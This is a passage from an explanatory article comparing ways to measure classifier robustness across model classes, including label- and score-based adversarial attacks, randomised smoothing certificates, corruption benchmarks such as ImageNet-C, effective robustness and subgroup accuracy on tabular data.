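For a generative forest, the perturbation applies to the probability of taking each branch. The calculation starts at the leaves, with the difference between the joint probabilities of the predicted class and a rival class. It then moves up the tree, averaging the two branches at each split using the least favourable branch probabilities allowed. The prediction is robust if the average over all trees is still positive for every rival class. The tree structure makes this calculation fast, but the method works only for generative forests.

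Detavernier and De Bock tested the scores on 11 datasets after removing all continuous features. The table gives the average accuracy of generative forests on the remaining predictions. Total uncertainty comes from ten more models trained on resampled data, and confidence is the probability of the predicted class.

| Share discarded | Total variation | Epsilon-contamination | Total uncertainty | Confidence |
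|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.96% | 83.83% | 84.06% | 83.81% |
| 25% | 86.54% | 86.21% | 86.54% | 85.25% |
| 75% | 89.77% | 89.73% | 88.72% | 84.21% |
| 90% | 90.52% | 90.23% | 87.82% | 81.44% |

The forests were less accurate on their most confident 10% of predictions than on their most confident 90%. Ten of the 11 datasets have two classes, where Lassance and De Bock's score ranks predictions exactly as confidence does. On those datasets it would have failed in the same way, while accuracy kept rising with the scores built for generative forests. The bottom row is noisy because no test set had more than 500 cases and some had far fewer, but the gap already exceeds five points at 75%.

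This conflicts with Lassance and De Bock's experiments, in which their general score beat one designed for generative forests. They had noticed a similar conflict with earlier work and suggested that its use of naive Bayes or discrete features might be the cause. Since the 2026 results include generative forests, discrete features seem the more likely cause, though nobody has tested this directly. The differences were much smaller for naive Bayes. With 90% of predictions discarded, accuracy was 91.6% using confidence and between 91.7% and 93.1% using the three robustness scores.

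Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best score because the ranking changes with the model and the share discarded. Their scores have one practical advantage over total uncertainty, since using them doesn't require retraining the model.

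## The case for one procedure that uses only a model's outputs

Suppose a hospital must choose among a logistic regression, a random forest and a rented online diagnostic service. The exact method for trees runs only on the forest, and CLEVER runs only on the regression. Neither runs on the rented service, because only its provider can inspect the model. But all three return a label for any patient record, so a procedure that needs only labels can test them with the same inputs, norm and amount of effort.

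Such a procedure also tests the whole system. If the rented service rounds its inputs before classifying them, the labels it returns reflect the rounding. An evaluator using gradients would need to know about that step and work around it.

### Searching with labels alone

Every input close to x usually has the same label as x, so small changes to x give no hint of where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump, a label-only attack from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, avoids this problem by starting on the far side of the boundary and working back:

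1. Find any input that the model labels differently from x, for example by blending x with more and more random noise.
2. Repeatedly halve the line between that input and x, keeping the half on which the label changes, to reach a point just beyond the boundary.
3. Try many points a tiny distance away in random directions. Average the directions that keep the changed label with the reverse of those that restore the original one.
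4. Step in the average direction, halving the step until the label is still different from x's.
5. Go back to step 2 from the new point.

In the linear example, x = (2, 1) gets a "yes" and (0, 0) gets a "no". The line between them crosses the boundary at (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 from x in L2. Suppose the first three random directions are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). The first and third give "no", so they stay as they are. The second gives "yes", so its reverse, (0, −1), replaces it. The average of the resulting three directions is 24 degrees from the best direction, (−0.6, −0.8), and more points would usually bring it closer. If each round used the exact best direction, the next two rounds would reduce the distance to 1.03 and then 1.01, compared with an r* of 1.

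The final point always has a different label from x, so its distance is an upper bound on r* for any model class. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that, when the score is smooth and has a clear slope at the boundary, the estimated direction approaches the gradient's as the random points get closer. They also proved that a version with exact gradients converges to a point where small moves along the boundary no longer reduce the distance to x, though other points on the boundary may be closer.

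They also attacked a model without gradients, a random forest that first turned each pixel of a digit image to black or white. When the cut-off between black and white was 0.1, about 96% of the altered images were within an L2 distance of 3 from the originals after 1,000 queries (requests for a label). With a cut-off of 0.5, the median distance took 3,000 queries to reach 3. The second forest was therefore much harder to fool with the same attack, though it was slightly less accurate on clean images (94.5% against 96%). The experiment did not compute r*, so we cannot tell how close the attack came to it.

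### Searching with scores

If the model also returns scores, the attacker can tell whether a change brings the input closer to a failure. In the three-tree ensemble, raising x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves the label at "no" but raises the total vote from −3 to −1. A label-only attack can't tell this change from a useless one.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), designed for images, uses a model's scores without estimating a gradient. Under an L∞ limit of ε, it first adds vertical stripes that shift each colour value by the full ε. It then picks a random square and sets the shift of every pixel in it to plus or minus ε, with one sign per colour. It keeps the change if the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one shrinks, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the search continues, and the attack stops when the model first gives a wrong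 label.

Like PGD, Square Attack either succeeds or fails at a fixed ε, and a success shows that r* is at most ε. On three ordinary ImageNet networks, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of images. Successful attacks took between 31 and 197 queries on average, depending on the network.

Random search can also expose gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ attacks, allowing L2 changes of up to 2.5. The network's accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 random restarts, but 2.4% under a single run of Square Attack, which uses random search.

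However, the attack is stronger on some model classes than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks process images through small square filters. When they changed the same number of randomly chosen pixels instead, the attack on a ResNet-50 needed an average of 339 queries, up from 73. Columns in a patient record have no spatial layout, so an evaluator would have to choose another kind of change. A weaker choice would make the forest look more robust than the network.

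Another option is to estimate gradients from scores and then run PGD. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, does this for 50 boosted trees trained on breast cancer data. The attack flipped 93% of the test predictions, with an average change of 0.048 of each feature's range. It failed on the other 7%, even when it could move every feature across almost its whole range. Other patients' records with the opposite prediction lie within that distance, so changes that flip these predictions must exist. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of failure as a warning sign of a broken attack, and the 0.048 average excludes these cases. The tutorial also warns that estimated gradients are less accurate and take a lot of computation.

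### A certificate from noisy copies

Attacks give only upper bounds on robustness, but randomised smoothing uses the model's predicted labels to obtain a lower bound. It builds a smoothed classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original model on each copy and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move before this majority can change. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class has probability p, the smoothed classifier's label stays the same for every L2 change smaller than

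R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof assumes nothing about the original model. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies get the same label, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof finds the most fragile model that fits the observed probability. If the top class gets 90% of the copies, that model has a flat boundary, perpendicular to the attacker's change and 1.28 standard deviations from x. Moving x 0.3 towards the boundary lowers the top class's share from 90% to 75%, and moving it 0.64 lowers the share to 50%. Any other model that gives the top class 90% of the copies keeps its majority until x has moved at least 0.64.

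Cohen and colleagues also point to a later proof that links this to the margin and slope in CLEVER. After smoothing, Φ⁻¹(p) cannot change by more than 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, whatever the original model was. Dividing 1.28 by a slope of 2 gives 0.64 again. Smoothing fixes the steepest slope in advance, so it doesn't have to be estimated from samples as in CLEVER.

The bound is exact for a linear model. The point (2, 1) is 1 away from the boundary, or two standard deviations, so 97.7% of the copies get "yes" and R is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

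In practice, nobody knows p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues label 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If this bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The number of copies limits the result, as these figures for a σ of 0.5 show.

| Noisy copies | R if 90% agree | R if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 0.45 | 0.91 |
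| 1,000 | about 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| No limit | 0.64 | No limit |

### The certificate covers the smoothed classifier

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original model's r* can be far smaller than R. Consider a tree that predicts "yes" when x₁ is between 0.41 and 0.42 and "no" otherwise. For an input with x₁ = 0.4, the tree's r* is 0.01. With σ = 0.5, about 99.2% of the noisy copies get "no", and R is 1.2. This bound is valid for the smoothed classifier, which never outputs "yes", but it is 120 times the tree's r*.

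*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, also describes smoothing as certifying a re-construed version of the model. A certificate therefore matters to a user only if the deployed system takes the majority vote. To get that vote from the rented diagnostic service, the hospital would have to send many noisy copies of each record and count the answers itself.

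The bounds from attacks and smoothing therefore apply to different classifiers. If HopSkipJump finds a change of 0.3 that fools the original model and smoothing certifies 0.64 for the smoothed one, the results don't conflict. To get both bounds for the smoothed classifier, an evaluator must attack it too. If each of its predictions uses 100 noisy copies of the input, an attack with 10,000 queries needs a million runs of the original model.

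| Procedure | Uses | Result | Queries per input in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Upper bound on r* | Up to 25,000 in the main comparison |
| Square Attack | Scores | Success or failure within ε | Up to 10,000 in the ImageNet tests |
| Randomised smoothing | Labels | Lower bound on the smoothed classifier's r*, with 99.9% confidence | 100,100 |

### Boundaries made of steps

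A tree's boundary is made of flat steps, so a label-only attack can get stuck at a point that isn't the closest one. The single tree in the section on trees predicts "no" at x = (0.4, 0.1). It predicts "yes" if x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ exceeds 0.7, or if x₁ exceeds 0.5 and x₂ exceeds 0.2. An attack that starts at (0.4, 0.9) and searches towards x meets the boundary at (0.4, 0.7), a distance of 0.6 from x. If the attack samples random points only within 0.1 of that boundary point, it finds a flat edge and estimates the direction as straight up. Stepping up and searching back towards x leads to the same point, although r* in L2 is 0.14.

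*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes the same trap. To reach a closer failure, the search may first have to move further from x, which attacks of this kind avoid. HopSkipJump also places its random points closer to the boundary as the number of features grows, so they are less likely to reach the next step of the staircase.

Starting the search from several points helps. From (0.9, 0.9), the first line search already gives a distance of 0.19. Zhang and colleagues move between combinations of leaves, changing one tree's leaf at a time, which finds smaller changes to the input than label-only attacks do. But their method needs the trees' structure, so it isn't a general procedure.

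Smoothing avoids this problem because averaging over noise turns a step-shaped output into a smooth function. The same formula gives equally valid certificates for a random forest and a neural network.

### How the query budget changes the result

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared HopSkipJump with two earlier label-only attacks on an ImageNet network. The table gives the median L2 distance over 100 images after each number of queries.

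| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

The same network's apparent robustness varies by a factor of 44. On ImageNet, the distance HopSkipJump found was still falling at 25,000 queries. A label-only distance therefore needs to be reported with the attack and the number of queries used.

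A fixed budget can still rank similar models. On CIFAR-10, a DenseNet had a smaller median L2 distance than a ResNet at all three budgets, and on CIFAR-100 the order was reversed at all three. But both models are convolutional networks. The attack may take longer on a forest than on a network, in which case a tight budget would make the forest look more robust than it is.

The number of queries a measure needs matters most for closed models. In 2019, Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 25,000 queries take 14 minutes for one image and almost ten days for 1,000 images. Smoothing needs 100,100 queries per image, which take 56 minutes. Companies may also block users who send many similar queries.

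Researchers continue to look for label-only attacks that need fewer queries. Examples include *GuidedRay* (2026), which covers attacks that aim at a chosen wrong label, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026). *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) drops the usual assumption that all queries count equally. For example, an attacker testing a content filter may want to avoid queries that the filter blocks. Someone evaluating their own model usually doesn't have this concern, so the number of queries is a reasonable measure of their effort.

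### The price of smoothing

More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys information needed for accurate classification. Cohen and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level σ for each radius.

| L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy without an attacker | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

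They trained these networks on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones often mislabels noisy copies. Smoothing an existing model without retraining it still gives valid certificates, but they may be tiny, or the procedure may abstain. A smoothing comparison between a forest and a network therefore partly measures which one learned to classify noisy inputs. Training both on noisy data can reduce this problem, but an evaluator can't retrain a closed model.

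Smoothing also suits some norms better than others. Gaussian noise gives an L2 radius, and a change of at most ε in each of d features can have an L2 size as large as ε√d, so an L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees only 0.64/√d in L∞. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values, that is about 3 of the 255 levels, compared with the 8 that RobustBench allows. For an ImageNet photograph, it is less than half a level.

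Other kinds of noise do not solve this. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that any noise that certifies an L∞ radius for every possible model must grow in proportion to √d on almost all pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that Gaussian noise is close to the best choice as d grows. Cohen and colleagues give a partial answer for L2. Larger images remain recognisable under more noise, so σ can grow with the resolution.

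For a patient record with 30 features, the L∞ guarantee would be about 0.12, which may be useful if the hospital has put its features on a common scale. The L∞ limit is therefore much less serious for tables than for photographs. Uniform noise between −λ and λ gives an L1 radius of 2λ(p − ½), which is 0.4 when λ is 0.5 and p is 0.9. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) provides L0 certificates for essentially any classifier and demonstrates them on decision trees.

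Several recent papers try to reduce the compute that sampling requires. *RRISE* (2026) lists methods that stop sampling once the radius has settled, use fewer copies for easy inputs, or reuse results from related classifiers, but all still require some sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) proposes proxy certificates that take less compute and have marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs, not for each one. Such guarantees could be enough to compare models, but not to certify one patient's diagnosis.

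Using too few copies makes a model look less robust than it is. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies, and certified accuracy was up to 30 points below accuracy under attack. The paper attributes the gap to the small sample. But the accuracy under attack counted only inputs that the model had already classified correctly, and the attack came from a different model (a set of boosted trees), both of which would widen the gap.

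### Smoothing for trees, tables and numerical predictions

For some simple models, a calculation can replace the sampling. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) did this for ensembles of one-split trees in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*. Because the noise is independent across features, they grouped the trees by feature, calculated the probability of each score for each group, and combined the groups one at a time.

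For example, take σ to be 0.5 for the three-tree ensemble at (0.4, 0.1). Noise pushes x₁ above 0.8 in 21.2% of copies, which switches trees A and B and gives a "yes". In another 20.9%, x₁ lands between 0.5 and 0.8, so only A switches. The answer is then "yes" only if x₂ exceeds 0.6, which happens 15.9% of the time. The total probability of "yes" is 24.5%, so p for "no" is 75.5% and R is 0.345. Because this calculation has no sampling error, the certificate is certain instead of 99.9% likely.

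Horváth and colleagues raised certified accuracy on established benchmarks to as much as four times that of earlier methods for tree-based models. They also certified about 2,000 MNIST images on an ensemble of more than 500 one-split trees in 1.2 seconds. This speed depends on the trees' structure, so the general procedure works best here when adapted to one model class. The certificate still covers only the smoothed ensemble, which can disagree with the original. At the point (0.76, 0.1), for example, the original predicts "no" and the smoothed version predicts "yes".

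Tables often mix numbers with categories, and separate certificates for the two parts do not guarantee that the label stays the same when both change. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a σ of 0.5 for the numbers and switches a two-valued category 20% of the time, and p is 0.9. At worst, changing the numbers by 0.3 lowers p to 0.75 and changing the category lowers it to 0.60, so the label stays the same under either change alone. Making both changes can lower p to 0.42, so the label may change.

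*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact worst case for such combined changes. The calculation involves a single threshold that a computer can find quickly. The paper tests the method on filters that check text and images together for unsafe content, and on a linear support vector machine trained on census records.

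Models that predict a number instead of a label have received less attention. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) certify how stable the smoothed prediction is. They found that including information about its gradient gave much tighter certificates on a task of predicting how far a digit image has been rotated.

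## The case for testing every model on the same changed data

Attacks and certificates both concern the worst change within some limit, but many failures after deployment involve no attacker. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe an eye-disease model that matched certified ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand because the lighting was poor. They add that resisting attacks may be vital for a self-driving car but irrelevant to an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus.

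On this view, an evaluator should identify the changes a model will encounter in use, apply them to the test data, and compare how well the models perform. The test requires only the models' outputs, so it works for every model class.

### A ratio for any algorithm

The simplest version comes from the Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017). The institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defined the robustness of an algorithm A on data X under a manipulation M as

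Robustness(A, X, M) = U(A, M(X)) / U(A, X).

U is any measure of usefulness the user chooses, such as accuracy. M can be any change to the data, although the institute was writing about attacks. If a forest's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.81 when a hospital changes its laboratory, the ratio is 0.81/0.90, or 0.9. ISO's standards on neural-network robustness also include statistical methods.

Comparing k algorithms under m manipulations takes k × m experiments, and the evaluator can then average each algorithm's ratios, giving more weight to likelier manipulations. The institute also asked when making a model more robust is worthwhile. Suppose that doing so lowers the forest's accuracy on ordinary data by 0.02, from 0.90 to 0.88, but raises it on changed data by 0.10, from 0.70 to 0.80. If q is the probability that an input has changed, the trade is worthwhile when q × 0.10 exceeds (1 − q)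 × 0.02, that is, when q is above one in six.

The ratio can favor the worse model. A model that drops from 0.60 to 0.59 scores 0.98, while one that drops from 0.90 to 0.85 scores 0.94, although the second is far better on both kinds of data. The ratio also depends on the choice of U, such as accuracy or error rate. A model that goes from 98% to 94% accuracy keeps 96% of its accuracy but makes three times as many errors. One that goes from 70% to 60% keeps 86% of its accuracy but makes a third more errors. Researchers still use the ratio. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022), for example, divides a model's average performance on shifted data by its performance on standard data.

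### How often a realistic change flips a prediction

A ratio describes a whole test set. An insurer whose model rejects a customer may need to show that this particular decision would have stood if the customer's data had been slightly different. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, propose a measure for such cases:

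1. Describe the errors that could affect this input as a probability distribution, using expert knowledge of the application.
2. Draw many altered copies of the input from that distribution.
3. Run the model on each copy and count how many get a different label.

The robustness of a prediction is one minus the share of changed inputs that flip it. For a model that predicts a number, any change in the prediction above a chosen threshold counts as a flip. The distribution of changes can differ from input to input, so a sensor that is less accurate at high temperatures is given wider errors there. For a categorical feature, the evaluator specifies how likely each value is to turn into each other value. The measure does not depend on whether the original prediction was right.

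Unlike a randomised smoothing certificate, this figure describes the original model, and the noise is meant to match real errors.

The distance to the nearest failure, r*, can't replace this probability because it doesn't depend on how the errors in different features are related. The linear example with weights (3, 4) has a score of 5 at (2, 1) and an r* of 1 in L2. Suppose each feature has a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1. If the two errors are independent, the label flips 16% of the time. If they are always equal, as when a drifting machine shifts both features by the same amount, the label flips 24% of the time. If they are always equal and opposite, the label flips about three times in ten million.

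The shape of the boundary also affects how often errors change a prediction. Scher and Trügler work out the case of a rule that predicts "yes" only when both features exceed a threshold. For an input that is 1 above both thresholds, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 flip the label 29% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat boundary at the same distance. The flip rate can also be lower than for a flat boundary, as with the tree in the last section that predicts "yes" only in a very narrow band. An attacker could easily exploit that band, but a measurement error will rarely move an input into it.

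They tested the measure on a small random forest that classifies iris flowers and on a neural network for radar data with 32 features, drawing 10,000 copies of each input. In both cases, the measure ranked the test inputs differently than the distance to the nearest failure did, and how closely the two rankings agreed depended on the assumed size of the errors.

Their most realistic test used a neural network that predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria will be below 10 km. Its ten weather variables come with ten alternative estimates for every hour, so the researchers could calculate the size of the errors, and how they were correlated, separately for each prediction. Most predictions were almost certain to stay the same despite those errors, and none had more than a 50% chance of changing. Distances to the decision boundary would not have shown either result.

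With 10,000 copies, the standard error of the flip rate is at most half a percentage point, however many features the input has. Cohen and colleagues used the same kind of sampling on ImageNet photographs. Scher and Trügler say their method suits only inputs with few features, because exploring the whole area around a point with many features would take too many samples. That is true of finding every failure, but estimating an average takes fewer samples.

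Describing the errors is the greater obstacle. Ten features require 55 variances and covariances, which can be estimated from the weather data, but a photograph with 150,000 features requires about 11 billion. Very rare failures are also hard to measure, whatever the number of features. If the prediction flips for none of 10,000 copies, the true rate could still be about 0.03%.

### Corruption error and its reference model

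For photographs, researchers usually apply one fixed set of changes to every image instead of modelling the errors in each input. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. They distinguish the average-case performance that ImageNet-C measures from the worst-case performance that attacks measure.

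Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The corruption error for corruption c is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, mCE, averages this over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7%.

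The mCE formula needs only error rates, so it would work for any image classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich say any reference model would do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into a plain average of error rates. But the choice of reference model can change the ranking of the models being tested, as in this invented example with two corruptions.

| | Error in fog | Error with noise | mean CE, reference errs on 50% and 90% | mean CE, reference always wrong |
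|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 60% | 63.3% | 45% |
| Model B | 40% | 48% | 66.7% | 44% |

Model A ranks above model B with the first reference but below it with the second. If the reference makes few errors in fog, every model's fog errors count for more. Even AlexNet's figures vary between papers, because researchers have prepared the corrupted images in slightly different ways. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) therefore names the earlier paper whose AlexNet figures it uses.

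mCE also falls whenever a model gets better at everything. ResNet-50's error rate on clean images is 23.9%, 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%, but it improved less on corrupted images than on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. If a model's error rises from 24% to 54% in fog while AlexNet's rises from 44% to 72%, its corruption error is 75%, but its relative corruption error is 107%, because its error rose by 30 points and AlexNet's by 28. By the relative measure, they found that networks had hardly become more robust between AlexNet and ResNet.

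A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, such as the image sliding sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames that get different labels, and Hendrycks and Dietterich again divide it by AlexNet's. On this test, a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made predictions considerably steadier, a benefit that testing only against attacks would have missed.

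The corruptions in ImageNet-C are less useful for testing newer models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models now learn from huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and compressed photographs. A high score on ImageNet-C may mean only that the model has seen such images before. The researchers created six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 models. Scores on a comparable version of ImageNet-C had levelled off, while scores on the new distortions varied widely.

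Li and colleagues also tested 19 people under laboratory conditions, and the best models matched or beat the best of them. The people's results are a reference that doesn't depend on any network. But the researchers set the hardest level of each distortion so that either people or one particular vision transformer could do no better than guess, so the test's difficulty depends partly on a neural network.

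*SwordBench* (2026) found a similar loss of difficulty. Only two of the ImageNet-C corruptions, both kinds of noise, consistently lowered accuracy across the networks it used. It left out the highest severity because the object was often no longer visible.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on shifted data made up of unedited images, such as a new test set collected in the same way as the original. They wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted data and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points, compared with five for the first.

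They therefore plot accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on standard data for 78 models with no special robustness training, and fit a line. The fit uses the logit of each accuracy, ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The line gives the expected shifted accuracy β for any standard accuracy, and effective robustness is the difference:

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on standard data).

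If the line lowers the logit by 0.5, a model with 80% standard accuracy should get 70.8% on the changed data, and one with 90% should get 84.5%. The first model in the example therefore has an effective robustness of +4.2 points and the second −8.5. Like corruption error, effective robustness compares a model with a reference, but here the reference is a population of models. A model with an effective robustness of zero is as robust as the models used to fit the line.

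A defence could raise effective robustness, ρ, while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted data, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that the defence causes. They found this pattern with adversarial training. When tested on neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points for one standard network design.

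The study contains the strongest evidence that robustness to attacks is a poor guide to robustness under ordinary changes in data. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to attacks and effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set was −0.05. For artificial corruptions it was only 0.24, so corruption error is almost as poor a guide. Taori and colleagues still say that adversarial examples are a real security problem worth studying.

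### Where the line holds

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that logistic regression, nearest neighbours and kernel machines follow the same line as neural networks when accuracy on changed data is plotted against accuracy on the original data. A line fitted to neural networks can therefore be used to compare a network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. For CIFAR-10 and a later reproduction of it, a single line through 1,060 models had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

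This is good for comparisons across model classes, but it also means the measure often adds little beyond ordinary accuracy. If every model lies on the line, the one with the highest ordinary accuracy is also the best on shifted data.

The exceptions to the linear trend matter more to a hospital. One of Miller and colleagues' datasets contains breast tissue images from several hospitals, and its shifted test set comes from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. A linear trend could not predict these scores, so each model had to be tested on the new hospital's images.

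### Models trained on other data

The line is also misleading when models were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it showed accuracy on a YFCC test set. A model scores lower on a standard test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts low accuracy on the changed data, and the model does better than predicted.

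Their replacement uses both test sets and fits a plane instead of a line:

logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on test set 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on test set 2) + b.

They also compared ImageNet models with models trained on LAION, a dataset collected from the web. The table shows effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four shifted test sets.

| Training data | Models | Line (ImageNet accuracy only) | Plane (both accuracies) |
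|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 14 | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Both, mixed | 56 | +3.32 | +0.16 |

An apparent gap of 11 points between the first two groups disappears. The plane also fits the data much better, with R² rising from 0.216 to 0.982 on a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Some models that Shi and colleagues had not used for fitting stayed above the plane, including one group of LAION models that was 7.5 points above it on the renditions.

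The plane works only if the evaluator knows what data every model was trained on, which rules out most commercial models. Shi and colleagues compared two training sets at a time, and comparing more would require training more models to fit the surface. The test sets must also cover the same classes. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found a negative average effective robustness for every model and attributes this to reference datasets that lacked some of the labels in the shifted ones.

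Pre-training can matter more than the type of network. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested four image networks with and without pre-training. On real-world datasets, the smallest convolutional network, ResNet18, was the most accurate of the four without pre-training, at 53.9%, compared with 50.6% for a vision transformer. With pre-training, the transformer came first with 70.9% and ResNet18 last with 61.6%. If a benchmark compared only the pre-trained versions, the transformer's advantage would seem to come from its design, although it depends on pre-training.

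*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the paths of moving objects such as cars, compares each model with two explicit references. The first is a naive predictor, which shows whether the model is any good. The second is a copy of the same model trained without the shift, which shows how much accuracy the model loses because of the shift. Reporting both comparisons prevents a weak model from looking robust because it had little accuracy to lose. The second requires retraining, so someone evaluating a closed model could report only the first.

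### Subgroups in tabular data

Most of this evidence comes from images. Few tests existed for tables, the usual format for tasks such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis, so *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced a set of them.

One simple shift in tabular data is a change in who the records describe. Accuracy on one subgroup shows how a model would perform if it were used only on that group, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these accuracies. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets about income, health, crime, credit and education. They divided each dataset into four groups by two characteristics, usually race and sex, and trained more than 340,000 configurations.

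Some of the models were neural networks trained with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss on an unfavourable reweighting of the training data. Tree ensembles are not trained this way, but at their highest overall accuracy they matched or beat every other method on worst-group accuracy in all eight datasets. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a popular implementation of gradient-boosted trees, was significantly better than the DRO methods on both overall and worst-group accuracy.

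Gardner and colleagues selected model configurations by CVaR as well as by accuracy. CVaR is the average loss over the worst-off share of people, and some DRO methods minimise it directly. Selecting by CVaR instead of accuracy significantly lowered the worst-group accuracy of two DRO methods but barely changed that of the tree models.

A model that only guesses can have a better CVaR than a much more accurate one. Suppose a model gives each of ten people a probability of 50%. With the usual log loss, everyone's loss is 0.69, so the CVaR for the worst-off fifth is also 0.69. A second model is 90% confident about everyone and right about nine of the ten. Its two largest losses are 2.30 and 0.11, so its CVaR is their average, 1.20, which is worse.

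The study's comparison mixes the effect of the training method with that of the model class, so it doesn't show that the model class itself makes trees robust. The DRO methods need a loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so Gardner and colleagues could apply them only to neural networks, which tend to do worse than trees on tabular data anyway. The result is still useful for choosing a model, especially because trees took much less computation. On the largest dataset, about 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on a single ordinary processor, while 3,250 runs of one DRO method took the equivalent of 58 days on a graphics card.

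## Whether robustness figures can be compared across model classes

A hospital could get an exact r* for a random forest, a PGD result for a neural network and a HopSkipJump distance for a rented service. These figures wouldn't give a reliable ranking of the models, even though all three might be L∞ distances on the same scale, because only the forest's figure is its true r*. The network and the service may be much easier to fool than their figures suggest.

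### The comparison test

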